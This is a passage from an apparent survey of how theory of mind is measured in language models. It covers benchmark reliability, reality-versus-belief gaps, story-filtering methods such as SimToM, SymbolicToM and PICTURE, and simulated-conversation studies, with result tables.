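Here p₀ is the share of items on which the two people agreed and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.565 on all 200 items and 0.851 on the 161 that remained. Part of this rise is automatic, because the procedure removes items on which people disagreed. It also changed the mix of items, since 36 of the 39 dropped items came from the 74 intended as contradictions, nearly half of that group. If a similar check removed half the items about ignorance from an observer benchmark, the answer key would become more reliable, but the benchmark would test ignorance less.

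A benchmark can keep its difficult items and report how much people agree on them. *CogToM* (2026) compares how often two experts agreed on each task with the average accuracy of models. On some tasks the experts agreed more than 90% of the time while models scored between 30% and 80%, so ambiguity probably did not cause most of those errors. Where experts disagree, a low score is much harder to interpret.

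Human accuracy is useful for the same reason. Yang and colleagues asked people and models whether a story contains a character who acts on knowledge the character couldn't have. People classified 76% of the stories correctly, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, classified 68% correctly. The model was therefore 32 points below full agreement with the answer key, but only 8 points below people.

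## What does the gap between the two kinds of question measure?

A model that gets 95% of reality questions and 70% of belief questions right has a gap of 25 points. Some of that gap may not reflect a weakness in theory of mind, because belief questions can be hard for other reasons. Psychologists have the same problem with tests for people. Quesque and Rossetti (2020), in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, reviewed the classic tests and concluded that most of them don't require the test-taker to represent another person's mental state.

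They set two criteria for a valid test. The first, non-merging, is that the test must require participants to keep another person's mental state separate from their own. In an example from Kim and colleagues, you and a friend both think the TV remote is on the sofa. If you say that your friend thinks so, nobody can tell whose belief you have reported. The second, mentalizing, is that no simpler process should explain a correct answer. Someone who sees a person laughing and says the person is happy may only have recognised what laughter looks like.

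False-belief tests meet both criteria, according to *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*. The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test does not, because people match photographs of eyes to mental states, which mainly requires recognising an expression.

For a language model, only the diagnostic items meet the first criterion. True-belief controls help with the second by exposing shortcuts, so a benchmark needs both kinds of item.

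Even a well-controlled score doesn't show how the model reached its answers. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) distinguishes matching people's answers from matching the computation that produces them. It illustrates the difference with the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but nobody would conclude that it recognises itself, or that people pass the test in the same way. Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement about language models comes from confusing these two standards.

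### Does a model have a perspective of its own?

The non-merging criterion assumes that the participant has a perspective that could be confused with someone else's. People have such a perspective, and *Does interference between self and other perspectives in theory of mind tasks* (Qureshi, Monk and colleagues, 2019) describes how it interferes with their judgements about another person's. Earlier research had linked this interference to inhibitory control, the ability to suppress irrelevant information or responses.

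Kim and colleagues hold that machines have no point of view of their own. If a model is an omniscient observer, its "own" perspective is whatever follows from the full text. This definition requires no claim about consciousness and makes non-merging easy to check.

If the full text interferes with a model's answers the way people's own knowledge interferes with theirs, most errors on diagnostic items should be omniscient answers. The networks of 2019 fit this pattern on ToMi, as did GPT-4o on a reworded version of ToMi. But o3-mini at high effort usually made the opposite error, which merging can't explain. It attributed outdated beliefs to people who had seen the change.

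A model also has expectations from its training, which are part of neither the scene nor the observer's experience. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally then moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there. If Sally instead moved the fork from the bedroom to the kitchen, the same expectation would produce a wrong answer, which would look like merging because the fork is now in the kitchen. Testing both versions would distinguish reliance on this expectation from merging.

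### Four outcomes for a pair of questions

Suppose a model answers a reality question and a belief question about the original kitchen story, in which Ana misses the move to the pantry. There are four possible outcomes.

| Reality question | Belief question about Ana | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right (pantry) | Right (fridge) | The model tracked both, or used a shortcut that works for this story |
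| Right (pantry) | Wrong (pantry) | It followed the milk but ignored what Ana missed, or assumed she could see into the pantry |
| Wrong (fridge) | Right (fridge) | It overlooked the move, so its answer about Ana is probably luck |
| Wrong (fridge) | Wrong (pantry) | It lost track of the story or confused the two questions |

The gap combines these outcomes into one number. Let b be the number of stories for which only the reality answer is right, c the number for which only the belief answer is right, and N the total. Stories with two right or two wrong answers cancel out, so

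gap = (b − c) / N

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 reality questions and 60 of 100 belief questions correctly. Both have a gap of 20 points. The first has b = 20 and c = 0, so it gets both answers right for 60 stories. The second has b = 40 and c = 20, so it gets both right for 40. The second model's belief answers are much weaker evidence that it tracks what Ana believes, because it got the reality question wrong in a third of the stories where it got the belief question right.

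A correct reality answer with a wrong belief answer is the most informative outcome, but even this can have causes unrelated to theory of mind. Hu and colleagues describe such failures as "wrong for the wrong reasons". In one of their examples, a story about a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" adds that Sam cannot smell or taste what is inside. Writers usually mention details because they matter, so a reader may infer that Sam has to rely on the label. A model that makes this inference could answer wrongly about Sam but still correctly identify the bag's contents.

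### The steps behind a belief answer

Working out where Ana will look takes at least four steps:

1. Parse the events: Ana leaves, and Ben moves the milk to the pantry.
2. Track the state of the scene: the milk is in the pantry, and Ana is outside the kitchen.
3. Infer who perceived each event: Ben perceived the move, and Ana did not.
4. Turn perceptions into a belief: Ana still thinks the milk is in the fridge.

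The reality question requires only the first two steps. The belief question adds the last two and also makes the first two harder, so the gap reflects both differences. A model needs only the milk's latest location to say where it is, but to say where Ana thinks it is, the model also needs the milk's earlier location and Ana's location when it moved. A model could lose track of Ana and still answer the reality question correctly. Researchers have therefore tried to test or supply the steps separately.

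### Supplying the perceivers

Jung and colleagues tested the third step by asking models to list the perceivers of every sentence or remark. On average, the eight models listed exactly the right people for 78% of the sentences in Percept-ToMi, which has 600 story-question pairs, and for 93% of the remarks in Percept-FANToM, which uses FANToM's conversations.

Two weak models lowered the Percept-ToMi average. GPT-3.5 Turbo got only 23% of the sentences right in true-belief stories, and Gemini 1.0 Pro got 43%. GPT-4 Turbo got 93% in those stories and 95% in the false-belief ones. Even with 95% accuracy per sentence, a model whose errors were independent would label every sentence of a 12-sentence story correctly only 54% of the time.

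To test the fourth step, Jung and colleagues supplied the correct perceivers, which on average helped much more with true beliefs than with false ones. The averages hide large differences between models, as some of the ToMi results show (in percentages):

| Model | True belief, story alone | True belief, with perceivers | False belief, story alone | False belief, with perceivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
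| GPT-4 Turbo | 74 | 98 | 78 | 72 |
| GPT-4o | 64 | 85 | 90 | 86 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 89 | 97 | 28 | 38 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 73 | 48 | 29 | 72 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 81 | 80 | 32 |

Jung and colleagues conclude that models are poor at inferring beliefs from perceptions. The false-belief scores support this conclusion, since even GPT-4 Turbo failed more than a quarter of these questions when given the correct perceivers. But the extra information did improve seven of the eight models' scores, averaged over true and false beliefs. The exception was Llama 3 70B, whose answers shifted towards the new location, while Claude 3 Haiku's shifted towards the old one.

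The FANToM results are harder to interpret. Given the correct perceivers, no model scored above 5% when a speaker had missed something. But this was a joint score over about eleven answers for each fact, so it could hide an improvement on individual answers.

Jung and colleagues attribute the failures to weak inhibitory control, because the models usually did much better when the researchers removed everything the observer had missed instead of just labelling it. The failures resemble the interference seen in people, but removing text could also help a model by making the passage shorter and the question easier.

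### Letting a program track the scene

PDDL-MIND, a system by Yi and colleagues, takes over more of the work. It uses the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal language that describes each action by its preconditions and effects. For instance, to grab an apple, a person must be where the apple is, and afterwards is holding it.

A language model first translates the opening scene into this format and then the story into a list of actions. An ordinary program executes the list, skips any action whose preconditions don't hold, and records the state after each step. The language model then uses this record to answer the question.

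The researchers tested GPT-4o on MMToM-QA, which has questions about people searching for things in an apartment, and on MuMA-ToM, in which several people act and talk. The scores are percentages.

| What GPT-4o received | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| The story, with instructions to reason step by step | 61.4 | 41.8 |
| A list of actions, without the program's record | 77.4 | 79.6 |
| The actions and the program's record | 88.3 | 88.8 |

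People scored 82.5% on MMToM-QA and 93.5% on MuMA-ToM. Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on complex benchmarks mainly because their parsing and state tracking are unreliable, not because they reason poorly about beliefs.

Turning the story into a list of actions accounts for 16 of the 27 points GPT-4o gained on MMToM-QA and 38 of the 47 it gained on MuMA-ToM. The list doesn't state what anyone believes, so this is strong evidence that much of the original difficulty came from parsing events as the stories present them.

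The evidence for state tracking is weaker, because the program also infers who perceived what and gives the result to GPT-4o. Its formal vocabulary includes "seen" for objects and "heard" for remarks. When someone opens a microwave, the program adds the contents to the list of things that person has seen. When someone speaks, it records which of the people present heard the remark. The last 11 points on MMToM-QA and 9 on MuMA-ToM could therefore come from better state tracking, from the records of what people perceived, or from both. Testing GPT-4o with a record of only where people and objects are would separate these explanations.

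Many of the gains also had little to do with beliefs. On MMToM-QA, the full system raised GPT-4o's score from 44% to 86% on questions about people's goals, but only from 85% to 91% on questions about beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's belief score was 93% with and without the system. The MuMA-ToM results support Yi and colleagues' conclusion more, because GPT-4o's belief score there rose from 58% to 89%.

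They also inspected 40 of the full system's remaining errors, 20 from each benchmark. In 13 cases, the program's record was wrong or incomplete. In the other 27, the record was correct, but GPT-4o drew the wrong conclusion. In one of these, Karen opens a fridge and a microwave, sees a bag of chips in the microwave, and closes the door without taking it. Asked whether she was probably looking for chips or a remote control, GPT-4o chose the chips. The expected answer is the remote control, since she left the chips behind.

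The 27 reasoning errors don't refute the researchers' conclusion, because once a program has removed most tracking errors, the remaining errors will tend to be of other kinds. The full system fails on about 12% of questions, so reasoning errors affect roughly 8% of all questions, far below GPT-4o's original error rate. But Karen's example is about a goal, so the 8% doesn't show how often the system fails on beliefs alone.

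Yi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from how well their predefined actions fit these benchmarks. When GPT-4o had to devise the rules itself, it scored 75% on MMToM-QA and 79% on MuMA-ToM, slightly below its scores with only a list of actions.

Researchers may also disagree about whether working out who saw what is part of theory of mind or a simpler process. If any step a program can perform counts as a simpler process, even the Sally-Anne test fails the mentalizing criterion, since a short program can track what Sally saw. It seems more useful to specify which steps a benchmark tests than to decide which of them count as theory of mind.

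### Listing everyone's beliefs

In *OmniToM*, a model reads a short social story and, instead of answering a final question, lists the relevant facts about the world, each person's beliefs, and what people believe about each other's beliefs. In a second task, the model labels every entry in a prepared list, for example by whether it is true and who has access to it. The benchmark has 895 stories and 22,343 entries.

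The models were better at listing facts than beliefs. *OmniToM* scores the lists with F1, which penalises both missing and unsupported entries. Averaged over nine models, F1 was 74% for facts about the world, 45% for people's beliefs about the world, and 46% for beliefs about beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score, 61.6%. The project's web page gives a maximum of 57.7%, which predates the Gemini 2.5 Pro result.

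This gap reflects more than how well models track perspectives. The story states most facts outright, but readers have to infer many of the beliefs and can reasonably disagree about which ones are worth listing. Only 788 of the 22,343 entries (about 3.5%) are false beliefs, so most of the benchmark doesn't require models to distinguish an observer's belief from a conflicting fact.

Knowledge access was one of the weakest areas in the labelling task. A model has to decide whether an entry is private to one person, shared by some of the people, or public to everyone relevant. Scores ranged from 56% to 75%, compared with 50% for always choosing the most common label. Some models had particular difficulty with shared entries. Mistral Small 24B labelled only 10% of them correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 78%.

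*OmniToM* concludes that models have trouble tracking what each person knows, shares or infers. The results support this, but some errors may come from how the labels are defined. A belief about a public event can still count as private if the person hasn't shared it, so a model could correctly identify everyone who saw an event and still choose the wrong label.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, after agreeing well with people on 21 stories. GPT-5 then judged the models' answers against those lists. Replacing GPT-5 with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge raised the scores by 14 to 19 points but barely changed the ranking of the models, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute scores.

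Listing beliefs and answering questions also seem to require partly different abilities. Gemma 3 27B came second of nine models at listing beliefs but last on ordinary multiple-choice questions about the same stories.

### Matching the questions more closely

Reality and belief questions usually have different answers, and a model may have to find different events to answer them. In *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, Getachew and Saparov (2025) instead matched each belief question with a factual question that has the same answer. Their program, StorySim, generates long stories in which people walk between rooms.

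In one type of story, Bob, Charlie and Alice are in the same room, and Alice leaves for another room. Charlie later meets Alice again without Bob, and Alice then moves once more. The program asks one of two questions:

- Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?
- When Bob and Charlie were in the same room as Alice, where did Alice go?

Both answers are the room Alice went to after the three were together. Either question requires a model to find that moment among 100 events, but the factual question describes the moment, while the belief question requires the model to work out which moment is relevant. The gap therefore mainly measures how well the model infers perceptions from events and beliefs from perceptions, including the extra layer of Bob's belief about Charlie.

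Getachew and Saparov gave GPT-4, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and several Qwen 3.5 models 100 stories for each type of question. All the models did far worse on the belief questions than on the factual ones. GPT-5.4 scored within nine points of GPT-4 on the belief questions, although GPT-4 is much older. In a third version, the characters are objects that someone moves around, which made little difference to the factual score for most models.

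Getachew and Saparov summarise their results with the "ToM Advantage", the number of stories for which a model answers only the belief question correctly minus the number for which it answers only the factual question correctly. This is c − b in the earlier notation, or the gap with its sign reversed. It was negative for every model, and they conclude that world modelling, the ability to follow what happens in the scene, sets an upper bound on theory of mind.

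The separate counts show that this is not a strict limit. GPT-5.4 got 19 factual questions wrong but answered the matching belief question correctly for 10 of them. With six possible locations, guessing would produce only about three correct answers. The wording of the factual question may have caused some of the errors on it. The Qwen models never got the belief question right when they got the matching factual question wrong.

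The models' errors also give little evidence that they confuse the observer's knowledge with their own. Getachew and Saparov expected models to give the omniscient answer, Alice's latest location, but found no significant evidence of this bias. In an analysis of older models, GPT-4 often replied that it didn't have enough information, and DeepSeek R1 often ran out of space while retracing everyone's movements. When models named a wrong place, it was most often the first room where the characters had met.

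The gap can also change without the model getting better or worse at reasoning about beliefs. In simpler stories, adding more characters greatly improved GPT-4's factual score but had almost no effect on its belief score, so the gap grew.

People find at least some of StorySim's belief questions easy. Twelve students each answered 50 of them and averaged 96%. They did not take the matched factual test, so we don't know how large the gap between their factual and belief scores would be.

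### Why the findings disagree

These experiments seem to identify different weak points.

| Work | Scenes | Models | Main weakness reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Short stories and conversations | Eight from 2023 and 2024 | Turning perceptions into beliefs |
| Yi and colleagues | Household activities and conversations | Mainly GPT-4o | Parsing and state tracking |
| *OmniToM* | Short social stories | Ten, mostly from 2024 and 2025 | Knowing who has access to what |
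| Getachew and Saparov | 100 movements between rooms | Models up to GPT-5.4 | Belief questions, even when a factual question has the same answer |

The first two conflict most sharply. Both teams told models what people had perceived, but this barely improved false-belief scores in one experiment and accompanied large gains in the other. One likely reason is that Yi and colleagues let the model reason before answering, while Jung and colleagues told it to answer without explanation. In a separate test on the original ToMi stories, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Claude 3 Sonnet's false-belief score from 28% to 88% but lowered its true-belief score from 89% to 61%, so reasoning didn't simply supply the missing step.

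The form of the help also differed. Jung and colleagues listed the perceivers after each sentence, so a model still had to collect the sentences that mattered for one person. PDDL-MIND does much of that collecting for the model by keeping a running list of what the person has seen and heard. Most of its gain on MMToM-QA also came from questions about goals, which ToMi doesn't include.

The results on tracking who knows what probably conflict less than they seem to. Jung and colleagues gave models a simple rule for who perceives what. *OmniToM*'s stories have no such rule, and its labels cover what people share and infer as well as what they see. A model could do well on the first task and badly on the second without any change in ability.

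StorySim's results are the hardest to reconcile with the view that benchmarks mostly test parsing and tracking. Its sentences are simple, and its factual questions also require a model to follow all three people, yet the gap remains. But its belief questions in this comparison are all second-order, while most of the evidence from PDDL-MIND concerns simpler beliefs and goals. The two papers also test different models, and newer models can still fail at a step that was not the main obstacle for GPT-4o.

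An experiment could test these explanations directly by giving the same models the same stories and supplying the result of one step at a time. It would need to include both true and false beliefs. If it tested only false beliefs, a supplied result that merely made a model favour the old location would look like better reasoning.

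## What happens when the model is shown only what the observer saw?

The most drastic way to help a model answer a question about an observer's beliefs is to delete everything the observer missed from the story. In the original kitchen story, this means deleting one event and asking the same question again.

| | Omniscient description | Observer-limited description for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the text | e1, e2, e3, e4 | e1, e2, e3 |
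| Last location of the milk in the text | pantry | fridge |
| Correct answer to "Where will Ana look?" | fridge | fridge |
| Is a model right if it names the last location? | no | yes |

The correct answer stays the same, but the question no longer tests whether the model can separate what Ana knows from what is true. The model and Ana now have the same information, so the model can answer correctly just by finding the milk's location in three short sentences. Jung and colleagues describe this as turning a false-belief story into a true-belief one.

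The difference between the two conditions estimates what it costs a model to hold back the extra information:

cost = accuracy with the observer-limited description − accuracy with the omniscient description

If a model answers 95% of false-belief questions correctly from the cut stories and 60% from the full ones, its accuracy is 35 percentage points lower with the full stories. The model can evidently read the sentences and understand the question. But the full story also requires it to work out that Ana missed the move, and gives it more text to process. A researcher can separate these difficulties by telling the model, in both conditions, who perceived each event.

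### The same question with and without the missed events

Jung and colleagues compared two conditions on five of their eight models. In one, the model read the full ToMi story with correct lists of perceivers added. In the other, a program had already used those lists to remove whatever the observer missed. The scores are percentages.

| Model | False belief, full story with perceivers | False belief, filtered story | True belief, full story with perceivers | True belief, filtered story |
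|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72 | 99 | 98 | 89 |
| GPT-4o | 86 | 99 | 85 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38 | 99 | 97 | 99 |
| Llama 3 70B | 32 | 98 | 81 | 68 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 61 | 97 | 89 | 76 |

On false beliefs, the models lost about 40 points on average, ranging from 13 for GPT-4o to 66 for Llama 3 70B. They already had correct information about who perceived what, so most of this loss must come from failing to use it while the missed event was still in the text.

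True-belief scores fell because the models no longer had the lists, which stated outright that the observer saw the move. The filter itself removes little from a story in which the observer saw the move. Compared with the plain story without lists, filtering raised all five models' true-belief scores, from 69% to 79% on average.

On FANToM, filtering helped some models much more than others. When a speaker had missed something, GPT-4o's joint score rose from 1% to 57% and GPT-4 Turbo's from 3% to 34%. The other three models stayed below 17%, so the missed remarks were only one of several obstacles for them.

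### Three ways to filter a story

Outside such experiments, nobody supplies a correct list of perceivers, and the filtering has to be part of the method.

SymbolicToM, which Sclar and colleagues published in 2023, is the program that Jung and colleagues later used to label Percept-ToMi. It keeps a graph of the true state of the scene, a graph of each character's beliefs, and further graphs for what each character thinks the others believe. Each link in a graph, or edge, states a relation, such as "the milk is in the fridge", and stores the sentence it came from. When the story reaches "Ben moves the milk to the pantry", the method goes through five steps:

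1. A model trained to detect contradictions finds the edges that the new sentence makes false, here "the milk is in the fridge".
2. A language model states the result of the action, "the milk is in the pantry", and the program adds it to the true-state graph.
3. Every character connected to the new edge counts as a witness. Ben is in the kitchen with the pantry, and Ana is not.
4. The program deletes the outdated edge from the true-state graph.
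5. It updates the witnesses' own graphs in the same way. The graph for what Ben thinks Ana believes changes only if both of them are witnesses.

To answer "Where does Ben think Ana will look for the milk?", the program takes the graph for Ben's view of Ana, collects the sentences stored with its edges, and shortens the question to "Where is the milk?" The language model then reads that the milk is in the fridge.

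With 100 questions of each type, GPT-4's scores on ToMi changed as follows (in percentages):

| Question | Story alone | With SymbolicToM |
|---|---|---|
| First-order, true belief | 83 | 98 |
| First-order, false belief | 73 | 94 |
| Second-order, true belief | 36 | 98 |
| Second-order, false belief | 64 | 89 |
| Reality | 100 | 94 |

SymbolicToM also worked better than training on new kinds of story. A GPT-3 model trained on 6,000 ToMi examples scored 98.5% on ToMi, but only 51%, 68% and 32% on three sets of stories with different structures. GPT-4 with SymbolicToM scored 100% on all three. It also answered every third-order question correctly, compared with 26% from the story alone, although the graphs went only two layers deep. But the answer to six of every eight of these questions was the object's first location, which makes the result less impressive.

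Shortening the question may matter as much as filtering the story. GPT-4o got only 66% of the true-belief questions right when given correctly filtered stories and the original questions, but it got all of them right with SymbolicToM. Jung and colleagues suspect that the simpler question explains the difference. However, SymbolicToM also takes account of both people in second-order questions, so the two conditions differ in more than wording.

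*Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) has the language model filter the story itself. The method, SimToM, follows simulation theory, the view that people understand others by first imagining themselves in the other person's position. The model is first given the story and asked which events Ana knows about. In a separate prompt, it is given only its own answer, without the full story, and asked where Ana will look.

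Wilf and colleagues compared several versions on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The scores are percentages of false-belief questions answered correctly.

| Version | ToMi | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| Full story, direct answer | 67 | 41 |
| Full story, reasoning step by step | 34 | 56 |
| Filtering and answering in one prompt | 59 | 51 |
| SimToM | 81 | 71 |
| SimToM with three examples of filtering | 86 | 91 |
| Story filtered by people | 96 | 96 |

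The people who filtered the stories did not see the questions. The model scored 29 points lower on ToMi and 55 points lower on BigToM with the full stories than with these filtered versions. When the model did the filtering itself, it recovered about half of that difference on each benchmark. The benefit disappeared when the model filtered and answered in a single prompt, because it still had the whole story and often answered with the true state of the scene. Using two prompts did not help by itself either. A version that reasoned in the first prompt and answered in the second scored 32% on ToMi and 37% on BigToM.

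SimToM's results on BigToM are less general than they look. The filtering prompt, which Jeon and Lee reprint, contained instructions to check whether the last sentence said that the character noticed the change, then keep the whole story if it did and only the part before the change if it didn't. A model following these instructions hardly needs to infer what anyone perceived. GPT-4 also did no better on these questions with SimToM (92%) than when it reasoned from the full story (93%).

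In PercepToM, a 2024 method by Jung and colleagues, the language model lists who perceives the event in each sentence, a short program keeps the sentences whose list includes the observer, and the model answers from those. GPT-4 Turbo's score on ToMi's false-belief questions rose from 78% to 100%. GPT-4o improved only from 90% to 92%, and did better (99%) by reasoning step by step from the full story. Llama 3 70B fell from 80% to 74% but reached 98% when the researchers gave the program correct lists, so its own lists must have been the problem.

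How these methods are set up also affects their scores. Jung and colleagues report that GPT-4o with SimToM got 45% of ToMi's false-belief questions right, whereas Jeon and Lee report 88%. The two teams used different samples of ToMi, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

### Keeping the story and stating what the observer missed

In August 2026, Jeon and Lee argued that hiding events from the model is the wrong remedy, partly because a filter usually has to produce a rigid format, such as a data structure or an exact subset of the story's sentences. Earlier research had found that rigid formats can impair a model's reasoning.

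They also object that filtering bypasses the ability it is meant to supply. Psychologists test inhibitory control with tasks such as the Stroop test, in which the word "blue" might appear in red ink and the participant has to name the ink colour. Someone who first changed the word to "red" would find the task easy, but would no longer be suppressing anything. Deleting Ben's move before asking about Ana simplifies the task in a similar way.

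Jeon and Lee first tested a version of Percept-ToMi that kept all the events but put a phrase such as "Liam does not know that" before each one the character missed. Scores on false beliefs rose substantially, and scores on true beliefs did not fall. Lists of perceivers had barely helped with false beliefs, perhaps because a missing name is harder to use than a statement that Liam doesn't know something. Such a statement also comes close to giving away the answer, so this result alone is weak evidence of a model's ability to track what Liam knows.

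Their method, PICTURE, therefore has the model write these statements itself. The first prompt contains the full story, the question and, for ToMi and FANToM, a few rules about who perceives what. It also includes an instruction to reason step by step about which events the character does and does not know about. The second prompt contains this reasoning and a request for a final answer. In the kitchen example, the model might write that Ana knows the milk was in the fridge but doesn't know that Ben moved it.

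Jeon and Lee tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama 2 models on BigToM, ToMi and FANToM. On false beliefs, PICTURE beat the best competing method in all twelve combinations, by 7.3 points on average. GPT-4o's scores on FANToM's belief questions show what changed (in percentages):

| Method | False belief | True belief | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 53 | 89 | 60 | 73 |
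| Reasoning step by step | 77 | 85 | 74 | 87 |
| SimToM | 80 | 85 | 91 | 69 |
| PercepToM | 79 | 93 | 91 | 75 |
| PICTURE | 92 | 80 | 85 | 90 |

PICTURE has the highest false-belief score and the lowest true-belief score. Asking what a person doesn't know may encourage the model to assume they don't know things they do. The other three models also did worse on true beliefs with PICTURE than when they answered directly. However, their direct answers scored only 11% to 18% on false beliefs, so they must usually have assumed everyone knew everything. On ToMi, GPT-4o showed no such trade-off and scored about 91% on both kinds of belief.

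The rules in the prompt account for part of the improvement. When GPT-3.5 Turbo reasoned step by step on ToMi, adding the same rules raised its false-belief score from 55% to 79% but lowered its true-belief score from 78% to 48%. Jeon and Lee say that adding the rules to other methods does not significantly improve them, which is true of the model's overall average but not of its false-belief score. PICTURE scored 84% on false beliefs and 72% on true beliefs, so most of its advantage over step-by-step reasoning with the rules was on true beliefs, the opposite of the pattern for GPT-4o on FANToM.

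The evidence that rigid formats cause the problem is also mixed. In one variant, GPT-3.5 Turbo reasoned freely as in PICTURE, then removed the events the character missed, and then answered. Its false-belief score on FANToM fell from 58% to 35%. The filtering step came after the reasoning, so its format can't have impaired that reasoning. Filtering may instead have introduced new errors, as Jeon and Lee suggest, or removed useful statements about what the character didn't know.

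Jeon and Lee also tested three newer but fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B. PICTURE again scored highest on false-belief questions, but on FANToM its lead over the next-best method was only about two points. Larger reasoning models may have less to gain, because many already work out who knows what before answering.

### What a filter cannot do

A filter can remove the evidence needed for the right answer. In one ToMi story, Liam sees a radish in a crate and leaves, then Owen moves the radish to a bottle. Using SimToM, GPT-3.5 Turbo kept only the sentences about Liam entering and leaving. It then answered "bottle", although the text it had kept mentioned neither container. Jeon and Lee inspected 50 false-belief questions and found that this filter dropped something the character knew in 30% of them and kept something the character didn't know in 18%. The corresponding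 rates for PICTURE's explanations were 6% and 2%.

Second-order questions depend on two people's views. If the question is where Ben thinks Ana will look, filtering the kitchen story to what Ben saw removes nothing, because he was there throughout. Filtering it to what Ana saw fails if she watches through the window without Ben noticing, because the filtered story still includes the move to the pantry. A correct filter has to work in two steps, as Lei and colleagues' procedure does.

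This may be why SimToM raised GPT-4o's first-order score on FANToM from 60% to 91% but lowered its second-order score from 73% to 69%. SymbolicToM has a separate graph for Ben's view of Ana, but its update rule treats witnesses as noticing each other. If Ana counted as a witness at the window, the program would wrongly record that Ben knows she saw the move. PICTURE is limited to questions about one person's knowledge, and it can also fail. In a ToMi story where Logan and Lucas are together until Lucas leaves, GPT-3.5 Turbo listed what Logan knew but never mentioned what Lucas had missed.

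A filtered story also doesn't work for the control questions. Removing e4 removes the only statement that the milk is in the pantry, so the model can't answer the reality question. Even a method that uses the true state for such questions can cause new errors by shortening the text. With SymbolicToM, Flan-T5-XXL's score on reality questions fell from 63% to 13%, partly because the model tended to name the room when the remaining text mentioned only one container.

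Sometimes the observer knows things the text doesn't say, and deleting parts of the text can't supply them. Wilf and colleagues tried SimToM on 30 questions from a set based on everyday writing. One concerned a blog post whose writer wondered why a romantic interest had not replied to a message. When asked for the romantic interest's perspective, GPT-3.5 Turbo made a good guess from a passing mention of studying, suggesting that schoolwork might have come first. In other cases, it invented facts, and once it based a whole perspective on a premise that wasn't in the text.

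The model must filter the story itself for a correct answer to show that it can track the observer. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 96% when people removed the events the observer missed, but those people had done the tracking. The same applies when a program does the filtering. In a comparison by Jung and colleagues, five models using SymbolicToM all scored 97.7% on false beliefs, so the remaining errors were probably in the graphs, and the models had little left to do but read. Such a result is a good reason to use SymbolicToM in an application, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how the five models differ in theory of mind.

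### When the model writes the conversation

Extra information hinders the model in these question sets, but it can help in a simulated conversation, because the model can use facts that a character has no way of knowing. Zhou and colleagues measured this effect in 2024 with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B. They ran 450 simulations per model and setting, using 90 social scenarios with five pairs of characters each. Every character had a private goal, such as buying a chair for $80 when the seller was asking $100, and some had secrets. GPT-4 rated how well the characters achieved their goals, from 0 to 10.

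| Setting | Who writes the lines | What the writer knows | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | One model writes both sides at once | Everything about both characters | 8.44 | 8.40 |
| Mindreaders | A separate model plays each character, turn by turn | Both characters' goals and secrets | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| Agents | A separate model plays each character, turn by turn | Its own character's goal and secrets | 6.95 | 7.49 |

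The Agents and Mindreaders settings differ only in whether each model knows the other side's information. Lacking it lowered scores by 0.50 points for GPT-3.5 and 0.81 for Mixtral. Mindreaders and Script provide the same information, but in Script one writer controls both characters, which raised scores by 0.99 points for GPT-3.5 and only 0.10 for Mixtral. Missing information therefore explains about a third of GPT-3.5's total gap between Agents and Script, and nearly nine-tenths of Mixtral's.

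Two of the tasks show why a high Script score overstates what a model could do as one of the participants. In the first, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common. A model writing the whole script sees both friend lists, so it can have a character ask about the mutual friend, Jacob, at once. The character is then acting on the writer's knowledge, which is the same mistake as giving the omniscient answer to a question about Ana. On average, the friend's name first came up 13% of the way through a script, compared with 39% of the way through a conversation between agents.

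The other task was bargaining over a second-hand item. The characters made a deal in 94% of the scripts, where one writer controls both sides and can make them agree. They made a deal in only 30% of the conversations between agents, who tended to leave when agreement seemed unlikely. Leaving can be the right decision if the price is too high, so the low rate isn't purely a failure. In this task, letting the agents see each other's goals did not raise their scores to the level of the scripts.

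Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripts and put it back in the Agents setting. Its overall score rose from 6.95 to 7.93, still below the scripts' 8.44, and its deal rate rose to 93%. They think it had become more agreeable rather than better at negotiating. They also report that it barely improved at finding mutual friends, where a model can't rely on naming the right person straight away without seeing the other agent's list. However, a table in their appendix shows the opposite pattern for the two tasks, so the overall score and the deal rate are safer evidence.

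Both models date from 2023, so the scores shouldn't be read as estimates for current systems. The comparison of settings still matters because readers need to know which setting produced a simulation's conversations to interpret them. Zhou and colleagues found that researchers often don't report the setting. Zhou's group had to read the code for a 2023 study of simulated characters by Joon Sung Park and colleagues to learn how the dialogue was generated, and found that the first version of the code used a method close to the Script setting.

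## Do models respect an observer's limits when nobody asks about them?

When Zhou and colleagues had one model write both sides of a party conversation, strangers mentioned a mutual friend before they could have known they had one. Nobody had asked the model what either stranger knew, whereas most benchmarks ask such questions and so hint that a character's knowledge matters.

In the kitchen story, a model may correctly answer "no" when asked whether Ana knows that the milk is in the pantry. But when asked to write Ana's reply to Cleo, who wants milk for her tea, the same model may have Ana say, "It's in the pantry." *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes explicit theory of mind, which is answering correctly what someone knows, from applied theory of mind, which is using that answer to predict or judge what they do. People can also have the first without the second.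 In the director task, adults often select an object that the person instructing them can't see.

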